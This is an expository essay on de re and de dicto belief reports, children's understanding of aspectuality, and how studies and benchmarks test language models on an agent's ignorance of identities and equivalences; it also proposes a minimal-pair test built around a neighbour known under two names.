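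Linguists usually represent the two readings using possible worlds. *Do Lawyers Misread the Law?* (Boivin, 2025) analyses a London court case in which the verdict depended on the difference between them. In the 1970s a tenant named David Smith installed wiring for a stereo in his flat and covered it with new flooring and wall panels. When he moved out, he tore them up to get the wires back. Under the law of fixtures the flooring and panels had become the landlord's property, but Smith thought they were his own. Is the following report true?

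Smith believed that he was destroying property of his landlord's.

With Bel(Smith, w₀) again standing for the set of worlds compatible with what Smith believes, the two readings are:

De re: ∃x [landlord's(x, w₀) ∧ ∀w′ (w′ ∈ Bel(Smith, w₀) → destroys(Smith, x, w′))]

De dicto: ∀w′ (w′ ∈ Bel(Smith, w₀) → ∃x [landlord's(x, w′) ∧ destroys(Smith, x, w′)])

Here w₀ is the actual world and w′ is any world under consideration. "∃x" means "there is a thing x such that", "∀w′" means "for every world w′", "∧" means "and", and "→" means "if … then". The expression "landlord's(x, w₀)" means that x belongs to the landlord in the actual world, and "destroys(Smith, x, w′)" means that Smith destroys x in w′.

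The two formulas contain the same parts in a different order. The de re formula requires the thing to belong to the landlord in the actual world, as the panels did. Smith destroys those panels in every world compatible with his beliefs, so the report is true. The de dicto formula requires that, in each world compatible with Smith's beliefs, he destroys something that belongs to the landlord in that world. The panels are Smith's in those worlds, so the report is false. The first court convicted Smith, and the court of appeal acquitted him. Boivin reads the conviction as resting on the de re interpretation and the acquittal on the de dicto one, though the judges did not use those terms.

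This notation cannot handle the Ortcutt case. If Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, then by the de re formula Ortcutt is a spy in every world compatible with Ralph's beliefs. But Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, so Ortcutt is not a spy in any of those worlds. No world meets both conditions, so the formula implies that Ralph, like Mara, believes everything. Quine's relation between a believer, a man and a property avoids this result because it does not define belief in terms of worlds. A possible-worlds account could avoid it only by including Ralph's two ways of thinking of Ortcutt, much as Crimmins and Perry do with their notions.

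The two formulas also fail to cover a case that Janet Dean Fodor devised in 1970, which Pross discusses in *Fodor's puzzle and the semantics of attitude reports*. Adrian has decided what kind of jacket to buy, without knowing that Malte's jacket is of that kind. "Adrian wants to buy a jacket like Malte's" can be true here. It is not true de re in the sense of the formula, because Adrian has no particular jacket in mind, and it is not true de dicto, because Adrian's plans do not involve Malte. So whether the believer is thinking of a particular thing is a separate question from whose description the report uses, and the second question is the one that matters for an agent's ignorance.

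### Which reading people accept

Most formal theories allow both readings, but that does not tell us what a competent speaker will say when asked. The linguists Yuhan Zhang and Kathryn Davidson wrote stories to find out. In one, Julie is judging a poetry competition and thinks that a remarkable poem about the ocean will win. She remembers hearing that Nicole, a famous poet, has entered a poem about the ocean, and concludes that this is the one. In fact a lesser-known poet called Elizabeth wrote it. Participants rated one of two reports:

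- Julie believes that Nicole's poem will win the competition. (true de dicto)
- Julie believes that Elizabeth's poem will win the competition. (true de re)

In the first study, from 2021, 120 native English speakers each read four such stories and rated two reports of each kind on a slider from disagreement to agreement. According to Boivin, 94% agreed with both of their de dicto reports and nobody rejected both. With the de re reports, 45% agreed with both, 37% with one and 18% with neither. People who disagreed tended to push the slider all the way to the end, so they thought the report with "Elizabeth's poem" was wrong, not just clumsily worded.

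Three further experiments by Zhang and Davidson (2024) show that people's judgments of de re reports depend heavily on the kind of mistake Julie makes. The first repeated the original design with a five-point scale, and participants again disagreed about the de re reports. Of the 51 participants whose data the researchers kept, 15 chose "highly agree" for both de re reports and 5 chose "highly disagree" for both. Answers also varied between stories. Few participants rejected "Mrs. Jackson believes that Grace's gift was sent by Mike", perhaps because the "by" phrase drew attention away from whose gift it was.

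In the second experiment, Julie reads the poems without the authors' names and does not know who wrote her favourite, so the sentence about Elizabeth's poem is now true only on a de re reading. The same sentence also followed a comparison story in which Julie has no particular poem in mind but, as a fan of Elizabeth's, expects whatever Elizabeth submitted to win. The ratings of 60 people were mostly favourable and did not differ reliably between the two stories.

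The third experiment compared the two kinds of mistake. When Julie did not know who the author was, 1 person out of 54 strongly disagreed with both de re reports. When she wrongly credited someone else, 9 did. Zhang and Davidson tentatively suggest that the wrong author gives readers a second description to choose from. On this account, readers expect Julie's view of things after "Julie believes" and then have to change perspective when they reach "Elizabeth's poem". This is nearly the reverse of reality bias, since many of these adults insisted on the agent's view where the facts would have made the sentence true.

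Boivin repeated the experiment with lawyers and non-lawyers, because the legal scholar Jill Anderson had argued that legal training makes people favour de re readings. The two groups hardly differed. Both accepted the de dicto reports and varied in their judgements of the de re ones. Boivin also timed the answers. People judged the de dicto reports no faster than the de re ones, so the preference for de dicto reports does not show that the de re reading is harder to find.

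These results are a better standard for testing language models than a theory that counts both reports as true. An answer key that accepts only "true" for "Elizabeth's poem" would mark many competent speakers wrong, and so would one that accepts only "false". People also answer differently depending on whether the agent lacks a description or has a wrong one, so a test writer who treats these cases as the same may blame the model for a difference that people show too.

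### Two tests from 2023

The first experiments on models, in Kamath and Bradford's *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, used pronouns rather than stories like Julie's. One example is "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met ___." On the de dicto reading, there may be no dentist outside Mary's beliefs, so the speaker must have met Mary. On the de re reading, there is a real dentist, whom the speaker may have met. The researchers measured how strongly RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in missing words, favoured "Mary" over "a dentist" for the blank. The version they used had extra training in working out what pronouns refer to.

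The test items varied the verb and the determiner. Thirty-six verbs, such as "believes" and "wants", allow a de dicto reading, while 12 verbs of perception, such as "sees", should not. The determiner was either "a", as in "a dentist", or "that", as in "that dentist", which points to someone real and so should permit only the de re reading. Combining these with two names, 60 nouns, 30 activities and three follow-up sentences gave 1,036,800 items. The theory predicts that the two changes interact. Replacing "believes" with "sees" should remove the de dicto reading of "a dentist", but it should matter little after "that dentist", which already lacks that reading.

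As expected, the preference for Mary was 2.58 points lower with verbs of perception and 2.89 points higher with "a" than with "that". The predicted interaction did not appear. The verb's effect was 0.52 points larger with "that" than with "a", the opposite of the prediction, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.152). RoBERTa seems to have added the effects of the two cues, even though one makes the other irrelevant.

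That is more informative about RoBERTa than about belief attribution. The items all come from a few short sentence templates, so they are less varied than a set of a million might seem. They also contain no information about what Mary knows. A model could reproduce the pattern exactly by learning how pronouns behave after certain verbs, and still accept every false report about Ralph.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions*, set a reasoning problem using sentences that a date made ambiguous, where only one reading could be correct. "In 2010, the pope was a native speaker of German" can be about Benedict, who was pope in 2010 (the de dicto reading), or Francis, who was pope when they wrote (the de re reading). Since people do not change their native language, and only Benedict's was German, the sentence must be about Benedict. The researchers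 generated similar sentences from the database Wikidata, about heads of government, coaches, company headquarters, military units and ships. They gave the model all the facts it needed and the two interpretations to choose between.

They tested four models, asking each either to answer at once or to reason step by step first. The table shows the percentage of each kind of item that each model got right, and its overall accuracy when it reasoned first.

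| Model | De dicto, at once | De re, at once | De dicto, reasoning first | De re, reasoning first | Overall, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala-13B | 42 | 47 | 51 | 54 | 52.2 |
| OpenAssistant (LLaMA-33B) | 79 | 36 | 84 | 51 | 67.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 10 | 82 | 48 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 20 | 99 | 67 | 83.2 |

Koala performed close to chance throughout. The other three models did much worse on the de re items, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 almost always chose the de dicto interpretation when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning helped, but GPT-4 still made a characteristic error. One sentence said that, "in November 2001", the birthplace of the head of a Prague district was Třebíč. On the correct, de re reading, this refers to the current head, Marie Kousalíková, who was born in Třebíč. GPT-4 rejected that reading because she was not yet head in 2001, but a de re reading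 only requires the description to be true now.

These sentences involve a date rather than someone's beliefs, and nobody in them is ignorant of anything, so they differ from the case of the people who refused to call the poem Elizabeth's. Schouten and colleagues also did not test people on the same items. Their result shows that GPT-4 in mid-2023 tended to overlook one of the two readings, even when given all the relevant facts. It does not show how GPT-4 would have handled Ralph, and much stronger models have long since replaced GPT-4.

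### Does John know a dancer?

*LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (Saba, 2024) argues that language models do not understand language, and some of its examples do involve what someone knows. Saba gave a model short texts and asked what followed from them. One text said that John knows Maria, who is a talented dancer, and the model inferred that John knows a dancer. Saba marks this wrong. In his view, we cannot conclude that John "(is aware that he actually) knows a dancer", because the text never says John knows that Maria dances.

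The words in brackets change the claim. "John is aware that he knows a dancer" certainly does not follow. "John knows a dancer" does:

dancer(Maria) ∧ knows(John, Maria), so ∃x [dancer(x) ∧ knows(John, x)]

In this use "knows" expresses acquaintance with a person, and semanticists usually treat its object as transparent, like the object of "met" or "sat next to". A simple check is to add "though he doesn't realise it". "John knows a dancer, though he doesn't realise it" makes sense, but "John knows that Maria is a dancer, though he doesn't realise that she is" sounds like a contradiction. French and German use different verbs for knowing people (*connaître*, *kennen*) and knowing facts (*savoir*, *wissen*). Saba's definition of a propositional attitude as an attitude towards a statement also supports the distinction, since the object of "knows" here is a person.

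"Mara knows Finch" sounds odd to many people, even though she knows Mr Okafor well, but this is poor evidence that "knows" is opaque here, and so a weak defence of Saba's answer key. People also resist exchanging names in "Clark Kent went into the phone booth", where no one's state of mind is at issue. A better defence is that John himself would answer "no" to "Do you know any dancers?" In a similar item, John knows Clara, who is a cellist and also a talented teacher, and Saba says that John should not confirm that he knows any talented teachers. Saba is right about what John would say, but that does not make "John knows a talented teacher" false.

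For other items, whether the model erred depends on exactly what it concluded. In one, John knows Stavros well, and Stavros has been elected mayor of Athens. It follows that John knows the mayor of Athens, provided that Stavros is in office, but not that John knows that Stavros is the mayor. Saba's explanation, that John need not know every fact about Stavros, rules out only the second conclusion.

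The answer key is right when "knows" is followed by a statement. If no one has told John that Mary is an intern, he can know the rules for interns without knowing that they apply to her. Another item is about whether Sara, who believes everything Galileo says, knows that Mars rotates on its axis. Saba is right that belief is not enough for knowledge. He adds that we shouldn't conclude even that she *believes* Mars rotates, because she might not know that Mars is "the red planet". That is true only on the de dicto reading. Sara has no competing idea about which planet Galileo meant, so she is like Julie when Julie did not know who wrote the poem, and most people accepted the de re report about Julie. Saba's examples therefore include real errors, but they can't be used to measure how often models ignore what an agent doesn't know, because some of the answers he marks wrong are right.

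### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested a 2025 or 2026 model on the de re and de dicto readings of belief reports. In 2024, Saba listed a test of these readings as under way. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) studied opaque belief sentences, but in the internal representations of older models.

The closest recent experiment tests descriptions but involves no believers. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, described which of six people were friends, enemies, parents and children of one another, then used phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". The task was either to name the person or to write out the structure of the phrase, here friend(parent(amber)). Two phrases with different structures can pick out the same person, which is a modest version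 of Frege's distinction between sense and reference. Five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, wrote the correct structure 95.0% of the time and named the correct person 79.8% of the time. The 32 people in the analysis, who saw only the shortest phrases, did better at naming the person (82.8%) than at writing the structure (71.1%).

Saba had argued that neural networks can work only with what expressions refer to, and so cannot handle differences in sense. These scores are evidence against such a broad claim, though in plain English a model can produce the structure by rearranging the words of the phrase. Evelo and colleagues anticipated this and also ran a version that replaced the names and relations with arbitrary letters, and the models still did better on structure. However, nobody in this small world has any beliefs. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou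 and colleagues, 2025) does not study belief either. It returns to the question of which earlier phrases a pronoun can refer back to, and finds that models and people agree on some of the tasks.

Zhang and Davidson's design would work for a current model with little change, as long as the stories were new ones that the model could not have seen in training. The design tests the sentence "Julie believes that Elizabeth's poem will win" after two different stories. In one, Julie has no idea who wrote the poem, and in the other she thinks Nicole wrote it. People accept the sentence more readily after the first story. A model that only checked whether the poem was Elizabeth's and whether Julie expected it to win would accept the sentence equally often after both.

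## When the agent does not know that two names belong to one thing

Oedipus married Jocasta without knowing that she was his mother. He thought of her as Jocasta and as his wife, but not as his mother. Psychologists use the term aspectuality for the fact that a person thinks of an object under some descriptions and not others. Mara's thoughts about Mr Okafor are also aspectual.

Since the 1980s, psychologists have been testing whether children take into account that an agent may not know two names belong to one thing. They found that a child who understands this can still fail if the question is confusing, and that a child can answer correctly without considering what the agent knows. Anyone who tests a language model faces the same two problems.

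### Why children who passed the false-belief test still failed

In the most direct test, children answer a question about wording. An experimenter tells a child that someone is looking for the thief, that the thief is the man with the curly hair, and that the searcher does not know this. The experimenter then asks, "Can we say that he is looking for the man with the curly hair?" The answer scored as correct is "no", but four- and five-year-olds, who usually pass the false-belief test, tend to get this wrong. Philosophers disagree about phrases such as "looking for", however, and Salmon would presumably accept the children's answer.

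Apperly and Robinson avoided that problem by asking where Heinz, the puppet, would go to get an eraser. Heinz did not know that the die was also an eraser. In tests of this kind, children did not reliably answer correctly until about age six or seven, about two years after they began to pass the false-belief test.

If those two years reflect a real gap in understanding, passing the false-belief test shows less than psychologists had assumed. A four-year-old could pass without understanding that people always think of things under some description, and so without fully understanding what a belief is. Apperly and Robinson believed their results measured that understanding.

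Another explanation is that the wording makes the task hard. The story has two erasers, so "an eraser" fits both, and the child must work out that Heinz can only want the one he would call an eraser. Adults often find this kind of inference difficult too.

Josef Perner and his colleagues proposed a third explanation, based on mental files. On their account, a word for a kind of thing, such as "die", opens a file in which a person collects information about the object, and "eraser" opens another. To see that both files are about one object, a child has to think about the files themselves while also thinking about Heinz. A word for a property, such as "red", opens no new file, so the account predicts that children will do better when Heinz is ignorant only of a property. Sprung, Perner and Mitchell found in 2007 that four- and five-year-olds did.

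### The bunny that was also a carrot

In 2015 Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues, in *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed*, cut the task down to a single object. One of their toys was a bunny that became a carrot when someone turned it inside out. A child played with it while a puppet called Susi was out of the room. The test then went as follows:

1. Susi comes in and watches the experimenter put the bunny in Box 1. She leaves again.
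2. The experimenter turns the bunny into the carrot and puts it back in Box 1.
3. Susi returns and watches the experimenter move the carrot from Box 1 to Box 2.
4. The experimenter whispers to the child, "Where will Susi look for her bunny?"

The right answer is Box 1. Susi has watched the toy go into Box 2, just as Mara has watched Finch at his desk, but she does not know that the toy is her bunny. Under Butterfill and Apperly's registration rule, a person looks for an object where she last encountered it, so Susi would look in Box 2.

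In one control condition, the question was where Susi would look for the carrot. In the other, Susi stayed and saw the toy turned inside out, so she knew that the carrot was her bunny. The right answer in both was Box 2.

Sixty children aged four and five took part, twenty in each condition. Each child also took one standard false-belief test with the same toy. Of the twenty who predicted the actions of an ignorant Susi, 15 passed the false-belief test, and 14 got the first trial right with a toy like the bunny. Fifteen got it right with a toy whose two sides differed only in a property, such as a sock that was red on one side and blue on the other. So the identity task was about as hard as the false-belief task, and it made no difference whether Susi was ignorant of a kind or of a property, which counts against the theory about files. Scores on the identity tasks correlated with scores on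 the false-belief test, at 0.51 for kinds and 0.61 for properties.

In a second experiment, 23 children aged three to six did two trials of each task. The correlations with the false-belief test were 0.81 for kinds and 0.69 for properties, and they fell to 0.70 and 0.51 after controlling for age and vocabulary. Most of the children failed a harder question about what Susi would say if asked whether she knew where the toy was.

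The reversible toys had a weakness, which Rakoczy and colleagues point out themselves. A child might think of the toy as a carrot with a bunny hidden inside it. Susi would then simply have missed something, as Maxi did, and nobody would have to grasp that one thing can be both. The third experiment therefore used a pen that was also a rattle. The experimenter hid it in her hand while moving it, so that Susi heard a rattle but saw no pen. Other trials used a toy figure called Peter, who put on a firefighter's uniform while the puppet was away and was unrecognisable in it. The 26 children, aged three to five, again did about as well as on the false-belief test, and the correlations were 0.78 for the pen and similar objects and 0.82 for Peter and a similar figure. (The paper's summary gives a total of 119 children, but the three experiments as described add up to 109.)

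Rakoczy and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made aspectuality look harder than it is, and that children come to understand false beliefs and aspectuality together, at four or five. They add that this may hold only for considered answers, citing 2013 work by Low and Watts in which quick, unspoken reactions tracked false beliefs about where an object was but not about which object it was. We would expect this limit in someone who relied on registration.

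### A shortcut that the controls do not rule out

The result is less secure than the correlations suggest. A child could predict where Susi will look for the bunny by naming the box where the toy was at the start. Children who used this shortcut would also pass the standard false-belief test, since Maxi's chocolate was in the cupboard at the start, and this would produce a strong correlation between the two tests. However, they would fail the controls, where the right answer is the second box.

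The group as a whole did well on the controls, and Rakoczy and colleagues take this as proof that the children were not simply repeating one answer. But they also report that in the two control conditions, children who had failed the false-belief test got 32 of 38 first-trial questions right (84%). Children who had passed it got only 24 of 42 right (57%), not much better than guessing. Children who fail the test tend to say where the toy really is, which is the right answer in the controls because Susi will look there. The children who passed are the ones credited with understanding aspectuality, but many of them seem to have said Susi would look in Box 1 whether or not she knew about the toy.

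Twenty-one children, each answering two such questions, are too few to settle this, and the second and third experiments had no control conditions. In the third, every child said correctly whether the puppet knew about the second identity. The children Apperly and Robinson tested could mostly do that too, but still answered incorrectly about which box Heinz would go to. So I think the experiments are good evidence that identity tasks need not be harder than false-belief tasks, and weaker evidence that children solve them by considering what Susi knows.

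### Intentions

Intentions are also aspectual. Oedipus meant to marry Jocasta but did not mean to marry his mother. In an experiment by Kamawar and Olson (2011), a boy called Mark decides to give a police officer the keys that the officer has dropped. The children know that the officer is Cathy's dad, but Mark does not. Only children aged eight and older denied that Mark meant to give the keys to Cathy's dad.

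*Children's understanding of the aspectuality of intentions* (Proft, Schünemann and Rakoczy, 2019) replaced the story with a game. Children chose toy animals for a farm and learned only afterwards that some were "Blickets", which made the players lose a sticker. When the experimenter asked whether they had picked a Blicket on purpose, five- and six-year-olds took account of what the player had known and did as well as adults. Four-year-olds, in a slightly simpler version, answered at chance.

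Other children learned about the Blickets before they chose. Proft and colleagues note that the question has no clear answer for these children, since a child who knows that the cow is a Blicket may still have picked it because it is a cow. More generally, someone who knows that two descriptions fit one thing may act on either description. A test of whether Mara knows that two names belong to one thing should therefore use questions about where she will go, not about what she does on purpose.

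### An early test on GPT-2 and BERT

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, the 2022 work on opaque belief sentences in older models, starts from a proof. Its researchers call a language strongly transparent if every expression in it has the same meaning wherever it occurs. They assume that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts. If an expression e stands between the words l and r, then

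meaning(l e r) = f(meaning(l), meaning(e), meaning(r)),

where f is whatever rule combines the parts. Suppose English were strongly transparent and "Superman" and "Clark Kent" had the same meaning. Swapping the names would then leave everything that goes into f unchanged, so "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" would have to mean the same as the sentence about Clark Kent. The researchers hold that the two sentences differ in meaning, so English is not strongly transparent. This is close to Frege's argument that words change their reference after "believes that", and Salmon would reject it at the same point, by denying that the two reports differ.

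The researchers suspected that models have trouble with expressions whose meaning depends on context. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on formulas of logic, then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to judge whether two formulas had the same truth value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time when each symbol had a fixed value. Its accuracy fell to 79.9% when the rules let a negation in one part of a formula flip the value of symbols in another.

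For English, they took GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, the largest versions of two models from 2018 and 2019, and built pairs of sentences that differed in one expression:

- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". The answer key counts these as not equivalent.
- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos". The answer key counts these as equivalent.

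The study used only pairs of expressions that the model itself could match, so a failure would not simply mean that the model had never connected Gagarin with the first space flight. A probe then classified the pairs as equivalent or not equivalent with 100% accuracy for both models.

That perfect score means very little, because the probe could get it by checking whether the sentence contained a verb like "wants". To remove this shortcut, the researchers joined a clause of each type into one sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Every item now contained both types of verb, and the right answer depended on which clause the change was in. Accuracy dropped to about what guessing would give:

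| Sentences with two clauses | GPT-2-XL | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs sorted correctly | 85.3% | 72.4% |
| Non-equivalent pairs sorted correctly | 15.5% | 29.6% |
| Overall | 50.4% | 51.0% |

The probes mostly predicted "equivalent". A simpler check measured how similar the model's representations of the two sentences were. In GPT-2-XL, it showed no reliable difference between the two types of verb. In BERT-large, only one version of the check showed a difference, and it was in the wrong direction.

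The two-clause test measures whether a model's representation of a sentence reflects the grammar of verbs like "wants", and it is well designed for that purpose. It does not measure whether a model takes into account what an agent doesn't know. The label on each item follows from the verb alone, and no item specifies whether the woman knows that Gagarin was the first person in space. If she knows, she may well want to meet him under both descriptions. In a footnote, the paper explains the label with the example of a neighbour of Gagarin's who believes that the Earth is flat, wants him round for dinner and has no idea that he went into space. The test does not include this example.

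Every pair in the test also consists of a name and a description rather than two names, partly because names that pick out the same thing in every possible world are harder to fit into the standard theory. The researchers expect that people without training would also call most of the "wants" pairs equivalent, so the answer key records a linguist's judgement that many ordinary speakers might not share. A model that passed would have learned that "wants" can block substitution, but it could still wrongly predict that Mara would take her letter next door.

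### What benchmarks call "identity"

Later benchmarks do have categories for beliefs about identity, and they test much stronger models. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 multiple-choice questions covering 31 abilities. One is understanding "identity false beliefs", which a person may have when something looks, sounds or smells like something else. The definition goes back to research on whether children can tell appearance from reality. The benchmark tests this ability with 40 questions about 20 stories, so each question is worth 2.5 percentage points. The table gives each model's percentage correct in English and Chinese, with and without an instruction to reason step by step first.

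| Model | English, at once | English, reasoning first | Chinese, at once | Chinese, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 72.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 60.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 57.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 75.0 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 80.0 | 62.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
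| GPT-3.5-Turbo (June 2023) | 77.5 | 60.0 | 82.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (November 2023) | 80.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 87.5 | 85.0 | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 90.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The graduate students who took the Chinese version got every question right. GPT-4 came close, and reasoning first usually lowered the scores. This isn't evidence that GPT-4 could nearly handle Mara's case, because the definition of an identity false belief concerns things that resemble other things, and her case with Mr Okafor involves no such resemblance. Someone who takes a wax apple for a real one has an identity false belief in this sense, and the story needs only one name for the apple.

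The mismatch is plainer in *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 8,513 questions that uses almost the same definition. All 130 of its questions about identity false beliefs belong to one task, which presents two different things that look alike. In the paper's example, Zhuoying has never seen a banana, Yichun has never seen a phone, and Yating has seen both. The question is why Zhuoying might pick up a banana and hold it to her ear. The answer is that she thinks it is a phone, whereas Yating would be pretending if she did the same.

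Zhuoying mistakes one thing for another that it resembles, whereas Mara takes one man for two. A model can solve the banana item with a rule such as "someone who has never seen a thing will take it for the most similar thing she knows", but that rule does not help with Finch. If the 130 questions follow the task's own description, none of them tests ignorance that two names refer to one thing, so even a perfect score on them would not show whether a model can answer the question about Mara. CogToM tested 22 models, and the best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% over the whole benchmark. It shows results for single tasks mostly as graphs and gives no number for the identity task.

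In *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), a model must list what each character in a story believes and then label each belief in seven ways, for instance as true or false and as stated or implied. One label records what the belief is about, with options including "Identity/Relation", location and emotion. The best models reached 85.95% on labelling when given the list of beliefs. Listing the beliefs was harder, with a best score of 61.63 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous beliefs. Models did worse when they had to work out which facts each character had access to.

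This format could in principle record Mara's false belief as "Finch and Mr Okafor are two people", with the label "Identity/Relation". But that label covers beliefs about both who someone is and how people are related, so a good score on it need not involve any mistaken identity. The 895 stories also come from ToMBench, which was not designed to cover people with two names.

A test in this format would need a careful answer key. Bawatneh and colleagues had people annotate 21 stories, used those annotations to choose the best annotating model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it write the reference answers for the rest. They also used GPT-5 to judge whether a belief that a model had listed matched one in the human annotations. For Mara's story, the judge would have to treat "Finch lives abroad" and "Mr Okafor lives abroad" as different beliefs, although both are about one man. Otherwise it would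 make the same mistake that the test was meant to find.

### Eight versions of one story

A direct test can be short. It needs minimal pairs, which are pairs of test items that differ only in the feature under test, here whether Mara knows that Mr Okafor is Finch. Both items could begin like this:

> Mara lives next door to Mr Okafor, who writes a newspaper column under the name Finch. On Saturday morning Mara reads in the paper that Finch has won a prize. Mr Okafor is at home, and she can see him through his window.

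One item continues, "Mara knows that Mr Okafor grows tomatoes, but she does not know that he is Finch." The other continues, "Mara knows that Mr Okafor is Finch, but she does not know that he grows tomatoes." The clause about tomatoes serves the same purpose as the second clause in the test on GPT-2 and BERT. It puts the words "does not know" in both items, so a model cannot pass just by reacting to those words and has to distinguish the items by what Mara does not know.

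Each item then has a question about action and a question about belief:

- Mara wants to hand Finch a card this morning. Will she go next door or to the newspaper's office?
- Does Mara believe that Mr Okafor has won a prize?

If she doesn't know who Finch is, she will go to the office, and most speakers would answer "no" to the belief question. If she does know, she will go next door, and the answer is "yes". The action question matters more, because philosophers who disagree about the belief report agree about where she will go.

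The whole set is written once with invented names and once with famous ones, such as "Samuel Clemens" for the neighbour and "Mark Twain" for the columnist. There are eight versions in total, which vary in whether the identity is known, whether the names are invented or famous, and whether the question is about action or belief. The famous pair appears many times in models' training data, which may make it harder for them to treat Mara as not knowing that both names belong to one person. Superman and Clark Kent would be a poor choice because the familiar story already includes someone who doesn't know, Lois Lane, and a model could get the unknown version right by recalling her.

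For the question about action, a model can give four patterns of answers:

| Mara does not know | Mara knows | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Next door | The answer depends on what Mara knows, as it should |
| Next door | Next door | Reality bias: Finch is next door, so the model sends her there |
| Office | Office | The model keeps the names apart whatever Mara knows |
| Next door | Office | The model has misread the story or is guessing |

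The third row shows why the test includes a version in which Mara knows that the two names belong to one man. A model could link "Finch" with the newspaper and "Mr Okafor" with the house next door, and answer with whichever place goes with the name in the question. If the test contained only stories about people who don't know that two names belong to one person, this model would answer every question correctly. It would even pass an extra question about where Mara will go to return Mr Okafor's ladder. It fails only when Mara knows, much as the shortcut available to Susi's audience fails only in the controls.

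For the same reason, a model should get credit for a pair only if both answers are right. A model that always answers "office" gets half the single questions right but none of the pairs, and a model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs. This matters because, in the probes on GPT-2 and BERT, an overall score of about 50% hid a strong preference for one answer.

Differences between answers to the two questions are also informative. Suppose a model predicts that Mara, who does not know that Mr Okafor is Finch, will go to the office, but answers that she believes Mr Okafor has won a prize. The model has kept track of what she knows. It may be reading the report de re, or answering as Salmon would, so marking it wrong would be a mistake. If it answers that she does not believe this but predicts that she will go next door, its answers resemble those of the children who knew what Heinz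 was unaware of but did not use that knowledge. A control question, "Does Mara know that Mr Okafor is Finch?", would show whether the model had followed the story. People should also answer all the questions, since Zhang and Davidson's experiments showed how much speakers differ over belief reports.

If a model passes with invented names but fails with Clemens and Twain, its own knowledge that they are the same person is probably interfering with its answer. The opposite result would suggest that it relies on familiar examples and can't yet apply the idea to invented names.

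A harder version would leave out the sentence about what Mara knows. The story could say instead that Mr Okafor told his sister about the column while Mara was listening, or while she was asleep upstairs. The model would then have to infer whether Mara knows, which adds the separate difficulty of keeping track of who heard what. In CogToM's See-Know task, which depends on who was in the room and awake, GPT-5.1 scored only 62%. A model that failed the harder version might have understood what follows from not knowing who Finch is but lost track of whether Mara was asleep. Giving it both versions would show whether that was the case.

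## When the agent does not know that two statements are equivalent

Ravi is baking bread. His oven's display reads 200°C, and he believes it. He is following an American recipe, in which the loaf goes in when the oven reaches 392°F. Ravi knows that Fahrenheit is another temperature scale, but he never learned to convert between it and Celsius. Does he believe that the oven is at 392°F?

Most people would say no. If his sister asked, Ravi would tell her he had no idea. His behaviour fits that answer, because he leaves the loaf on the counter and goes to look for a conversion table. Anyone who predicts what Ravi will do by converting the temperature for him will wrongly expect him to put the loaf in straight away.

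If Ravi instead assumed that a bigger number always means a hotter oven, he would believe that the oven was *not* at 392°F and would turn it up. In both cases he doesn't know that the two statements are equivalent, but only in the second does he have a false belief about the oven.

### How everyone becomes a perfect reasoner

The possible-worlds account cannot describe either version, because it counts Ravi as believing whatever is true in every world compatible with his beliefs. Suppose that p entails q, which means that q is true in every world where p is true. Then:

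1. Ravi believes p, so p is true in every world compatible with his beliefs.
2. In all of those worlds q is true as well, because p entails q.
3. So Ravi believes q.

Closure is the principle that an agent who believes something also believes what follows from it. The possible-worlds account of belief implies closure, so it doesn't need to be assumed separately. "The oven is at 200°C" and "the oven is at 392°F" entail each other, so on this account Ravi believes both or neither. He also believes every truth of logic and mathematics, since these hold in all possible worlds. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

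Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention that this problem also matters in computer security, where designers may want to reason about an attacker who cannot factor a very large number. A number has the same factors in every possible world, so on the standard account the attacker already knows them.

A weaker form of closure says that someone who knows p, and who also knows that p entails q, knows q. Even this rule, combined with the possible-worlds account, implies that Ravi knows the oven is at 392°F. He does not know the conversion, but "if the oven is at 200°C, it is at 392°F" is true in every world, so the account implies that he knows this conditional.

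### Fortnights and fourteen days

One might blame the worlds, and say that Ravi's two statements differ in meaning even though they are true in the same circumstances. In 1950 the philosopher Benson Mates showed that there is trouble even with statements that have the same meaning. His argument works for any pair of synonyms, such as "a fortnight" and "fourteen days":

- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the sale lasts a fortnight believes that it lasts a fortnight.
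- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the sale lasts a fortnight believes that it lasts fourteen days.

The first sentence is surely true. The second is false if anyone has doubted what it describes, and some philosophers have. The two sentences differ only by a synonym. If Mates is right and synonyms have the same meaning, defining belief in terms of meanings instead of possible worlds does not help.

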